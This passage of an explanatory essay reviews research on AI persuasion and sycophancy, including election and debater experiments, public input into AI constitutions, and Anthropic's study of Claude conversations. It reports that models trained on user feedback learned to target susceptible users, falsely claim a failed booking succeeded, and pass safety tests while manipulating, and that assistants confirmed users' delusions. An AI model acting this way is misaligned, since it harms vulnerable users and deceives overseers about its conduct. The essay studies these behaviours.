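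Another reader thought this went too far, since the heads of AI companies would gladly accept a way to keep AI under control because losing control could kill them too. Dai was unsure how much of the trouble comes from conflicting interests and how much from mistakes, and he pointed out that the two may not be separate. If everyone would reach the same values after enough reflection, today's conflicts are really mistakes.

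Dai objected mainly to spreading power. He suspected that the head of an AI company is more likely than the average person to care about these philosophical questions. The commenter replied that individuals sometimes do the right thing, whereas corporations nearly always follow profit. A company head who wanted to slow down would face pressure from investors, and would give in, lose the job or fall behind competitors.

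Dai answered that, on this account, company heads would be easier to persuade if power were more concentrated, so that they had no investors or competitors. Spreading AI among many owners would leave all of them competing in markets. He considered markets a definite problem but was unsure whether concentrated power was good or bad in itself. He proposed overriding markets, for example through international agreements and government bans.

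The commenter's last reply was that the pressure comes from the chance of gaining huge power over others, which countries would feel as an arms race even without markets. If power were spread out, the commenter argued, competition would return to ordinary economic levels and leave people some room to do what is right. This is plausible as long as nobody can pull far ahead. But giving many people access to AI doesn't prevent one of them from pulling ahead later, so the commenter's plan needs enforceable limits just as Dai's does. Both remedies are political, and Dai and the commenter disagree about whether to break up power or use it to restrain markets.

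The argument about interests works well for some versions of Ruth's case. If the animal-rights group had secretly paid the assistant's developer to recruit and keep volunteers, a law could ban the payment, and courts could enforce it by checking the accounts. Nobody would have to decide whether Ruth's values were good. A ban would probably do more than requiring the developer to disclose the payment, since the warnings and labels about sponsored books did little to change what people chose.

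In the original case, however, Ruth wants the influence herself, and nobody is paying to influence her. *How political blinders hinder thought* makes the same point about flattery. Many users demanded GPT-4o back when OpenAI replaced it with a less flattering model, although a morally better assistant would flatter people less even if that reduced profits. Companies profit from flattery only because their customers like it. More competition would make this worse, since an assistant that raised Ruth's doubts would lose her to one that didn't.

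### Problems older than AI

Governments spread propaganda long before computers existed. Slot-machine companies were studying how to keep gamblers playing decades before chatbots, as the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll describes in *Addiction by Design* (2012). Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2017 that political polarisation in the United States had grown most among the groups least likely to use the internet, such as the elderly. If new technology is not the main cause of such problems, redesigning it may not do much to solve them. On this view, societies should rely on what they already have, such as limits on advertising, independent news organisations, treatment for addiction, and friends who notice when something is wrong.

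This is a useful warning against blaming AI for everything that goes wrong with people's judgement. But a problem being old doesn't mean the old remedies will still work. For example, fraud is much older than the telephone, but police need telephone records to investigate telephone fraud.

Many of the old remedies work because other people can see the influence. A regulator can watch a television advert, and a rival can answer it. When a new member of a church or party asks an older one to strengthen his faith, the older member has limited time and patience, and other people often know about their conversations. Ruth's assistant is available at any hour, writes its messages for her alone, and never gets tired of her doubts. Her friends may notice that she has become more certain, but they can't see why.

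Her friends could still help if she kept seeing them, so designers have a reason not to let an assistant suggest dropping them. Even a remedy as old as the help of friends can depend on a decision about technology.

### Choices that designers can't avoid

A company that accepts all three political claims might decide to stay out of moral questions until voters have settled them, but its assistant still has to answer Ruth. It can encourage her, with or without mentioning the arguments for medical experiments, or it can refuse. It can stop after one conversation or send her a message every morning. Each of these choices affects what Ruth will come to value, so the company has to choose a default.

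A fair procedure can supply the general rules, but this difficulty would remain. Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that general principles rarely determine what to do in a particular case. He cites findings that the principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial portion of the data companies use to teach models which answers people prefer. Voters might agree that an assistant should respect people's commitments and be balanced, but those principles conflict in Ruth's case, and somebody has to decide how much weight to give each.

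Laws against manipulation raise a similar problem. If a legislature banned assistants from exploiting their users' weaknesses, an inspector would have to find out whether Ruth's assistant had done so. Even the researchers behind the DISARM interface often disagreed about which tactics a chatbot had used. Razeghi adds that auditors who test a model on a fixed collection of text can miss failures that appear only in the answers it produces once people are using it. An inspector might have to read private conversations, or trust another AI to read them.

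Not every law needs this kind of detection. Lawmakers can ban secret sponsorship, forbid companies to pay staff according to how long users stay, or require assistants to let people export their data and leave. Inspectors can check these business practices, which is a strength of the political approach. But such rules don't apply to an assistant that makes Ruth more devoted simply because she asked it to.

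Detecting manipulation is becoming a problem within politics too. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a system in which an AI helps people work towards agreement on a policy. A second AI model first checks each participant's written opinion for attempts at manipulation, and the final discussion includes only opinions that follow the system's rules. One rule forbids any attempt to "disrupt, mislead, or bias the consensus process". Another forbids mentioning AI. These rules make sense as protection against hidden commands to the machine, but a strict reading of the second would exclude an honest opinion about how to regulate AI. It is also hard to say when persuading other citizens becomes biasing them, and a designer has to decide this before the democratic discussion can start.

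### Public input into the rules for AI

Several projects have tried to combine the two approaches by letting the public help write rules that engineers then build into a model. The best known uses constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns partly by judging answers against a written list of principles, its "constitution". In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about a thousand Americans to propose principles and vote on them. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) reports that the researchers selected them to represent the country by age, gender, income and geography. The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own.

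The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that covers the project, says the publicly guided model showed less social bias than the one trained on the standard principles. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), it performed at least as well overall. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle from the exercise, about respecting the rights of disabled people, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. This was a small change, and Anthropic decided which principle to take.

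OpenAI has run a similar exercise on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, originally from more than 50 countries. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that they largely agreed with the document and that the company changed some of the rules where they didn't. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) puts the agreement at 80 per cent and reports that the changes included new guidance on political content. OpenAI also says it will keep revising the Model Spec, so a mistake in one version need not last.

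Whether this makes the rules democratic is disputed. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, argue that crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and constitutional AI all fail to deal adequately with reasonable moral disagreement. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are methods for putting values into a machine, and that each can be used with values chosen by experts or by the public. This seems right, but it means that using one of these methods doesn't by itself give a model democratic authority. A thousand well-chosen people can tell a company what the public thinks, but they can't make the company act on it, and nobody elected them to speak for everyone else.

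*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes to give the job to democratic countries that build their own models. Citizens would repeatedly help to draft a constitution, test a model that uses it, criticise the results and revise the text. The paper argues that big companies aren't fully accountable to anyone because they design their models for use everywhere. A government would at least answer to its voters. But governments don't always make good use of public input. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which looks at consultations about AI in the United States, Australia and Colombia, argues that policymakers are not really listening. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) says that experienced organisations dominate public comment on American regulations, and suggests that AI could help ordinary people take part. It also raises the question of how much the AI should shape what they write,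 which is Ruth's problem again, within the process meant to solve it.

None of these exercises centred on requests like hers. The public constitution's emphasis on objectivity suggests that many people would want her assistant to mention the case for medical experiments. But people who support objectivity in general may object when an assistant questions their own cause. A survey could test this by asking them about both.

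*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that making AI democratic takes more than writing the rules, because the public also needs a way to raise problems together once a system is in use. This would suit harms that users recognise, such as a model that keeps giving dangerous medical advice. If Ruth's assistant had succeeded, she would have seen no harm to report. Her sister might have wanted to complain, but would not have seen any of the conversations.

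## How strongly AI persuades people in experiments and in the field

Ruth's sister would have less to worry about if chatbots were bad at changing people's minds. Researchers have tested how persuasive they are on roughly 100,000 people since 2024. A typical experiment measures opinions out of 100 before and after a conversation with a chatbot, as Orchinik and Rand did, and compares the change with that in a control group, which has a neutral conversation or none. An effect of 10 points means average agreement ended up 10 points higher than in the control group, not that 10 per cent of people changed sides.

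### Conspiracy theories and candidates

An early experiment used AI persuasion to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 people who believed one to describe it and the evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the chatbot's claims as true.

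Each side can use this result. Many psychologists had thought that conspiracy beliefs meet deep needs and resist evidence, so weakening them in one conversation is impressive. But the chatbot moved people towards the truth. Simon and Altay (2025) note in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a sceptical review of AI's effect on elections, that it did not reduce belief in conspiracies that really happened, such as the CIA's secret MK Ultra programme. The psychologist Robbie Sutton pointed out in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* that most participants still believed the theory afterwards. Later work found that chatbots can also increase belief in conspiracy theories, so the experiment doesn't show that they persuade only when they are right.

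*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots on voters before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each voter talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Lin and colleagues describe these effects as larger than those usually found for video adverts.

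The smaller American effects fit Kalla and Broockman's explanation of why campaigns fail, because nearly all Americans already had a firm opinion of Trump. But Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of human campaigners' effect late in a general election was zero, so even 4 points supports the view that AI persuasion is a serious matter. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Lin and colleagues surveyed people straight after a conversation, while the campaign experiments measured the effect that remained in ordinary life. On the other hand, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion, according to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), so voters who didn't know might have moved further.

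### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest experiments tried to find out which features of a chatbot make it more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 AI models, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Talking to GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

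Larger models were more persuasive, but Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds only about 1.6 points. The training that developers do afterwards mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points.

They also tried something close to the search that Dai fears. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one that the second model predicted would persuade most. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive, but leading commercial ones only about 0.6 points more. It also made a model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. The result supports Dai's claim that an attacker can measure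 success and train for it cheaply, though the gains were modest. Choosing among a dozen or so replies is a very shallow search, so the result doesn't show what a deeper one would find.

Tailoring the argument to the individual helped even less. Giving the models information about a person's views and background added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1 point. This favours the sceptics, because many warnings about AI persuasion assume that a model with detailed information about someone can use it to persuade them.

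Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were most persuasive when told to provide facts and evidence. These models shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral concerns, was less persuasive than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

However, only about 81 per cent of the chatbots' claims were accurate across all the experiments. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. Nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in the average condition.

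The false claims seem to be a side effect of making so many claims. A model pushed to produce more facts may run out of accurate ones. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both this study and the one on voters, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." The false claims are a reason to doubt chatbots' reliability, but the result also means that a persuader gives up little by being honest, so Dai's honest assistant could be very convincing without lying.

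### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether they were talking to an AI or a person. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human persuaders, the best of whom could win up to £1,000, included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten British policy questions and had about eight hours of paid time to research them.

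| Human persuaders | Number of people | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their persuasive effect rose to 9.7 points, though the increase could have been due to chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

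The AI normally wrote replies of about 294 words in less than a second, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it lost its lead and did exactly as well as the debaters. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. That number closely tracked how persuasive the conversation was.

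This is the strongest evidence that AI can already out-argue people in writing. The AI seems to win mainly by saying more, which is less alarming than a special talent for finding weak points in someone's mind. But nobody running a campaign would choose to slow it down, so the AI would keep this advantage in practice.

The conversations also count against Mercier's confidence in people's defences. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. Simon and Altay cite a large review which found that people are good at telling false news from true news and, if anything, tend to be too sceptical. Both findings may be right, because someone judging a single headline can stop and think about it, which is much harder when dozens of claims arrive in fourteen minutes.

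People's behaviour is harder to change than their stated views, so Hackenburg and colleagues also tested donations. Participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on political behaviour. It found that a chatbot's effect on attitudes can predict its effect on actions poorly, and that conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to act.

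### How long the effects last

Persuasion matters less if its effect fades. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) asked Americans whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents. A conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the share in favour by about 13 percentage points, but only about 5 points remained five weeks later. Most other studies found a similar decline.

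| Study | What the chatbot changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Belief in a conspiracy theory | The effect was still present after two months |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Support for an immigration policy | About 5 of 13 points after five weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Opinions on policies | 36 to 42 per cent after one month |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Preference between candidates | About a third after more than a month |
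| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Opinions on policies | 1.9 of 12.9 points after five to ten months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Donations to charity | No detectable effect after about four and a half months |

The longest follow-up took place in September 2026, when 2,782 people from the experiments with debaters and canvassers rated the same policies again. The AI's remaining effect was small but probably real, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.4 to 3.3 points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could easily be chance.

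The fading of these effects supports the sceptics, at least for single conversations. In the earlier toy model, a user and an AI drifting together led to a bad outcome only if nothing else pulled the user back. Something clearly does pull people back on policy questions such as immigration or taxes, where news, friends and party loyalty put constant pressure on their opinions. Changes in conspiracy beliefs may have lasted longer because participants learned that particular pieces of evidence were wrong and heard nothing new to replace them. Nobody knows whether a change in values would fade or last.

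Repeated conversations could offset the fading. Suppose someone talks to the same chatbot once a month, each conversation moves him 10 points, and 40 per cent of his total shift remains by the next one. He will be 10 points from his starting view after the first conversation, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third. Eventually he will be about 7 points away just before each conversation and 17 just after it. By then, a person who had only the first conversation would be almost back where he began.

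This assumes that the tenth conversation moves him as much as the first. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. The nearest evidence is a trial described by Simon and Altay, in which 1.7 million American voters saw an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with very little effect. However, adverts can't answer a voter's objections, as an AI can in conversation.

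### Getting people to have the conversation

The sceptics' main argument is that campaigns will find it hard to get people's attention. Participants in these experiments were paid to talk to a chatbot, whereas a campaign has to find people willing to do it. Simon and Altay argue that content has no effect until someone sees it, however well a machine has written it. They point out that voters already receive far more political messages than they can take in and mostly get their news from a few sources they trust.

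Chen and colleagues tested this by buying adverts on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot about politics. A version that offered a dollar for doing so reached 8,253 people, of whom 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. The researchers estimate that this advert would win about 57,000 votes if half of American adults saw it and responded at that rate.

They also estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per vote, compared with $100 for online video adverts. The cheapest method was to recruit people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each conversation cost $2.39, and a lasting effect of 5 percentage points means one extra supporter for every twenty conversations, or about $48 per supporter. But Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States.

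The comparison with adverts depends heavily on Chen and colleagues' assumption that a chatbot would be as effective in real life as in their experiment, while an advert would keep only 1 per cent of its effect. The 1 per cent figure was the lowest given by any of the 12 experts they asked. The median expert said 14 per cent, which would bring the cost of adverts down to about $7 per vote. Video adverts would then be much cheaper than chatbots, and they are also easier to use on a large scale.

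Chen and colleagues found that chatbots using models from 2024 and early 2025 were no more persuasive than real campaign adverts, but this part of their case is now out of date. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models and found that they outperformed the adverts. Campaigns still have to find people willing to talk to a chatbot.

Ben Tappin, who worked on both of the large British studies, generalizes the argument in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one. The number of people who see a message therefore usually matters more than how persuasive it is.

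### A worked example

Suppose a conversation shifts opinion by 10 points, 40 per cent of the effect lasts, and 2 per cent of the population has the conversation. These numbers are invented, though the experiments make them plausible. The average lasting shift across the population is then 10 × 0.4 × 0.02, or 0.08 points. If 50 per cent have the conversation, it is 10 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 2 points.

| Case | Immediate shift | Share of people exposed | Share of effect that lasts | Average lasting shift |
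|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 points | 2 per cent | 40 per cent | 0.08 points |
| More persuasive chatbot | 20 points | 2 per cent | 40 per cent | 0.16 points |
| Wider exposure | 10 points | 50 per cent | 40 per cent | 2 points |
| Wider exposure, faster fading | 10 points | 50 per cent | 15 per cent | 0.75 points |

When few people talk to a chatbot, doubling its persuasiveness barely changes the outcome. This is a good reason to expect small effects from campaigns that have to recruit their listeners.

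The argument is much weaker for the companies that make popular assistants. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so these companies don't have to buy attention. Most of these conversations are not attempts to persuade, and a 10-point shift would be far too high an estimate for them. But a company that decided to favour one side could reach a large share of the population without advertising.

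An average also doesn't show whose views changed. In the starting case, the lasting shift is 4 points for each person who had the conversation and zero for everyone else. Whose views changed hardly matters in an election unless it is extremely close. It matters more for Dai's fear of a few corrupted people with powerful AI, because that danger depends on which people the chatbot reached.

### When both sides have persuasive AI

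Campaigns usually have opponents, and their efforts may cancel out. If half of the people in the starting case talk to a chatbot that favours a policy and half talk to an equally persuasive one that opposes it, the average shift is zero. This fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that persuasion is weakest when voters have heard both sides. The cancelling-out argument is strong for elections between well-funded parties.

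Rivals' efforts to persuade people cancel out only if the rivals have similar resources and reach. A small charity may not match a large company, although Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap AI could help such groups compete. They also point out that even if both sides had equal access to AI, the firms that supply it would still hold power, because they can decide which positions their models will produce arguments for. And when someone asks an assistant for private advice, there may be no rival at all. The user of Dai's honest assistant hears the other side only if the assistant presents it or he looks for it.

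### What happened in elections

Countries with nearly half the world's population could hold elections in 2023 and 2024, and many people predicted that AI would disrupt them. Simon and Altay conclude that it didn't, and that older influences such as politicians' willingness to lie mattered far more. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no significant evidence that AI had altered any results. There were real incidents, such as calls to up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting.

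This record favours the sceptics, because the predictions were specific and largely failed. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, since most of the fears in 2024 concerned fake images, recordings and articles, and few voters are likely to have had long conversations with a chatbot used to win their vote. An effect of 0.08 points would also be too small to see in an election result. Hackenburg and colleagues say political campaigns and covert influence operations now reportedly use AI to hold written conversations with the public, so elections from 2026 onwards will be a better test.

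The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finds that evidence from outside the laboratory is limited. It calls for more research under realistic conditions, though this is hard because manipulating people in their ordinary lives raises ethical problems. The report also says that tests of AI's abilities may overstate or understate its persuasive effects, and that the risk could rise sharply as developers train models further and people come to depend on them, or level off because of real-world complications.

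### Attitudes and values

Nearly all of these experiments measured opinions about a policy, a candidate or a factual claim, but the human safety problem is largely about values. Suppose a man's support for a higher minimum wage rises from 40 to 50 out of 100 because a chatbot tells him that earlier increases cost few jobs. He still wants good wages and low unemployment. Only his beliefs have changed, as the reader who challenged Dai about wrong values would have predicted.

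Facts worked better than moral reframing, which suggests that many of the shifts were of this kind. This may also limit how much AI can change people's values. If a chatbot's advantage comes from the number of checkable claims it can make, the advantage should shrink on questions with few facts to offer, such as Dai's puzzle about the computer game. The chatbot might then be only as persuasive as a coached debater. This guess favours the sceptics and still needs testing, and a coached debater available at any hour would still have considerable influence.

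A few studies come closer to measuring effects on values. Simon and Altay mention work from 2025 in which conversations with AI reduced prejudice towards undocumented immigrants. Prejudice depends partly on false beliefs about a group, but it also affects how much someone cares what happens to its members. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues showed people advice from ChatGPT on whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice influenced people's judgements even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence. More reassuringly, Landes and colleagues found that people weigh a chatbot's moral advice without simply accepting it. Both studies of moral advice concern judgements about particular cases, and someone can change his mind about a case without changing what he cares about.

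The donation experiment is similarly ambiguous. People who gave more to Save the Children may have come to care more about distant children. Or they may have cared just as much as before but learned that a small gift does some good, since the chatbot was told to stress what donations achieve. The effect on giving was no longer detectable a few months later.

Even a large and lasting change in values wouldn't by itself show corruption, because people who came to care more about distant children might still approve of the change on reflection. The experiments measured how much people changed, and sometimes how long the change lasted, but not whether they would approve of the change once they knew how the chatbot had caused it.

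## What ordinary use of AI assistants does to judgement

Most people use chatbots that haven't been instructed to persuade them. They ask for help with things like fixing a spreadsheet, understanding a rash, or working out whether they were unfair to a sister. Dai's worry also covers these conversations, because he thought an AI could corrupt people's values just by searching for what they like. The evidence mostly concerns sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with users and flatter them when independent judgement would help them more.

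### How training on approval rewards agreement

Developers usually train an assistant partly on people's ratings of sample answers. A preference model, which works like the reward model in the DeepMind proposal, rewards the assistant for answers that people would probably like. Developers now also use other methods, such as written principles, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) say in *Who's in Charge?* that human feedback still plays a central role.

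Suppose a man asks whether he was right to shout at a colleague. The assistant could tell him he wasn't and explain why, or it could tell him his anger was understandable. If raters score the kinder answer even slightly higher because it is nicer to read, training makes the assistant a little more likely to take the next user's side. This is a small version of Dai's search for what people like.

The same reward can teach a model to treat people differently. If 1,000 recovering alcoholics tell an assistant that they want a drink, 980 might approve only of honest advice and 20 only of encouragement to drink. An assistant that is honest with everyone would get 980 approvals, one that encourages everyone would get 20, and one that can tell the groups apart and gives each the response it approves of would get all 1,000. A developer who read 50 random conversations from this third assistant would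 have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing only honest advice.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this behaviour in a simulation, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other AI models played its users and rated its answers with a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, let it talk to more simulated users, and repeated the cycle.

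| Situation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the fault | To claim the booking had worked, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
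| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles and became more extreme. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy conversations with a mixture of users. Even when only 2 per cent of them were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while giving the others proper advice. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

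Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data barely reduced the problem, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another AI to remove bad conversations from the data worked somewhat better, but the model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

The simulation made targeting easier than it would be in real life, because each susceptible user came with a written background that clearly hinted the user was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated ratings don't represent typical users. They argue that a small minority of people who rate answers this way would be enough for a model to learn to target them.

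Sharma and colleagues later found milder results with a more realistic preference model, which had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 invented prompts that tempt an assistant to take over someone's judgement, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest barely changed the share of bad ones, so the preference model did little to encourage or discourage manipulation.

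### What flattery does to people in experiments

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts whose writers the forum's readers had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

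They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people had an eight-round conversation with a chatbot about a real quarrel of their own. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper). People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated their chances of using it again 13 per cent higher.

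In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel, read a reply, then wrote to the other person. Half of those who read a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who read a critical one. Participants who believed a human had written the reply trusted it more than those who believed an AI had, but the flattery affected both groups about equally.

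These results may exaggerate the effect of an ordinary assistant, because the flattering chatbot was compared with a critical one. Some of the difference may come from criticism making people feel guilty rather than flattery making them feel right. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as agreement. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some of the people who saw no need to apologise may have been right. Even so, whether the chatbot flattered or criticised people clearly affected how they judged their own conduct.

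In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was an ordinary version with no special instructions about agreement, one was told to put accuracy above agreement, and two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees. In separate tests, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The accurate version still ended up right 82 per cent of the time, the ordinary one 60 per cent, and the most sycophantic one 9 per cent.

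But people found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The instructions didn't separate agreement from warmth, so people may have disliked its tone more than its honesty. People changed their opinions in about 37 per cent of discussions, with no detectable difference between versions. Their confidence fell in 14 per cent of discussions with the accurate version and 4 per cent of those with the ordinary one, though this finding was less certain after Naveed and Fain allowed for the number of tests they had run.

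### Evidence that assistants improve judgement

None of these experiments compared people who used an assistant with people who made up their minds alone. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) made this comparison in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision. In one, people decided how much money to give to somebody else. They first said whether they were leaning towards giving little or a lot. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, and all made a final choice.

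The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. But it brought the choices of people with opposite initial leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations on average across the tasks. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with right answers. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 per cent expected the two groups to move further apart.

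This is probably because the chatbot's answers contained enough useful information to outweigh its bias. A version instructed to be more sycophantic brought the groups together less, so flattery did have an effect. But even this version left them no further apart than if they had decided alone.

This is the best evidence that ordinary assistants help people decide well, although accuracy improved only slightly. It is harder to interpret for moral decisions. People's choices would also become more alike if everyone followed the same bad advice. The rise in accuracy shows that this didn't happen in general, but nobody can check accuracy when the question is how generous to be. People's confidence rose about as much in tasks without right answers as in tasks with them.

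Some evidence points the other way. In a classic experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people trying to discover a hidden rule tended to test only examples that fitted their first guess. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports a rule-discovery study of 557 people that compared AI feedback that confirmed their guesses with feedback that could disprove them. Conlon and Schwardmann take this study as evidence that AI may strengthen the habit Wason found. An assistant can do this without saying anything false, by offering only examples that fit the person's guess.

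People seem to like roughly the amount of flattery they already get from AI assistants, so the experiments also disagree less than they appear to about whether people want it. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred a flattering chatbot to a disapproving one. Naveed and Fain found that making an ordinary assistant more sycophantic didn't improve its ratings, while making it less sycophantic lowered them. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. Companies therefore have little reason to increase or reduce the flattery.

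### Anthropic's study of real conversations

Experiments can't show how often assistants distort judgement in daily life. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for such distortion in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations and the researchers saw only summaries. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. A more capable model graded the rest for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, take over their moral judgements, or make personal decisions for them.

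| What the model looked for | Share of conversations | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076 per cent | 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048 per cent | 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against his own values | 0.018 per cent | 1 in 5,600 |
| Severe vulnerability in the user | About 0.3 per cent | 1 in 300 |

When the assistant contributed to a false belief, it usually did so by confirming what the user already suspected, for example that relatives or government agents were following him, and the user came back with more. It rarely invented the belief. When people asked who was right in a quarrel, the assistant called absent partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" without hearing their side. Some people sent partners or relatives messages that the assistant had written and then regretted it, saying things like "it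 wasn't me".

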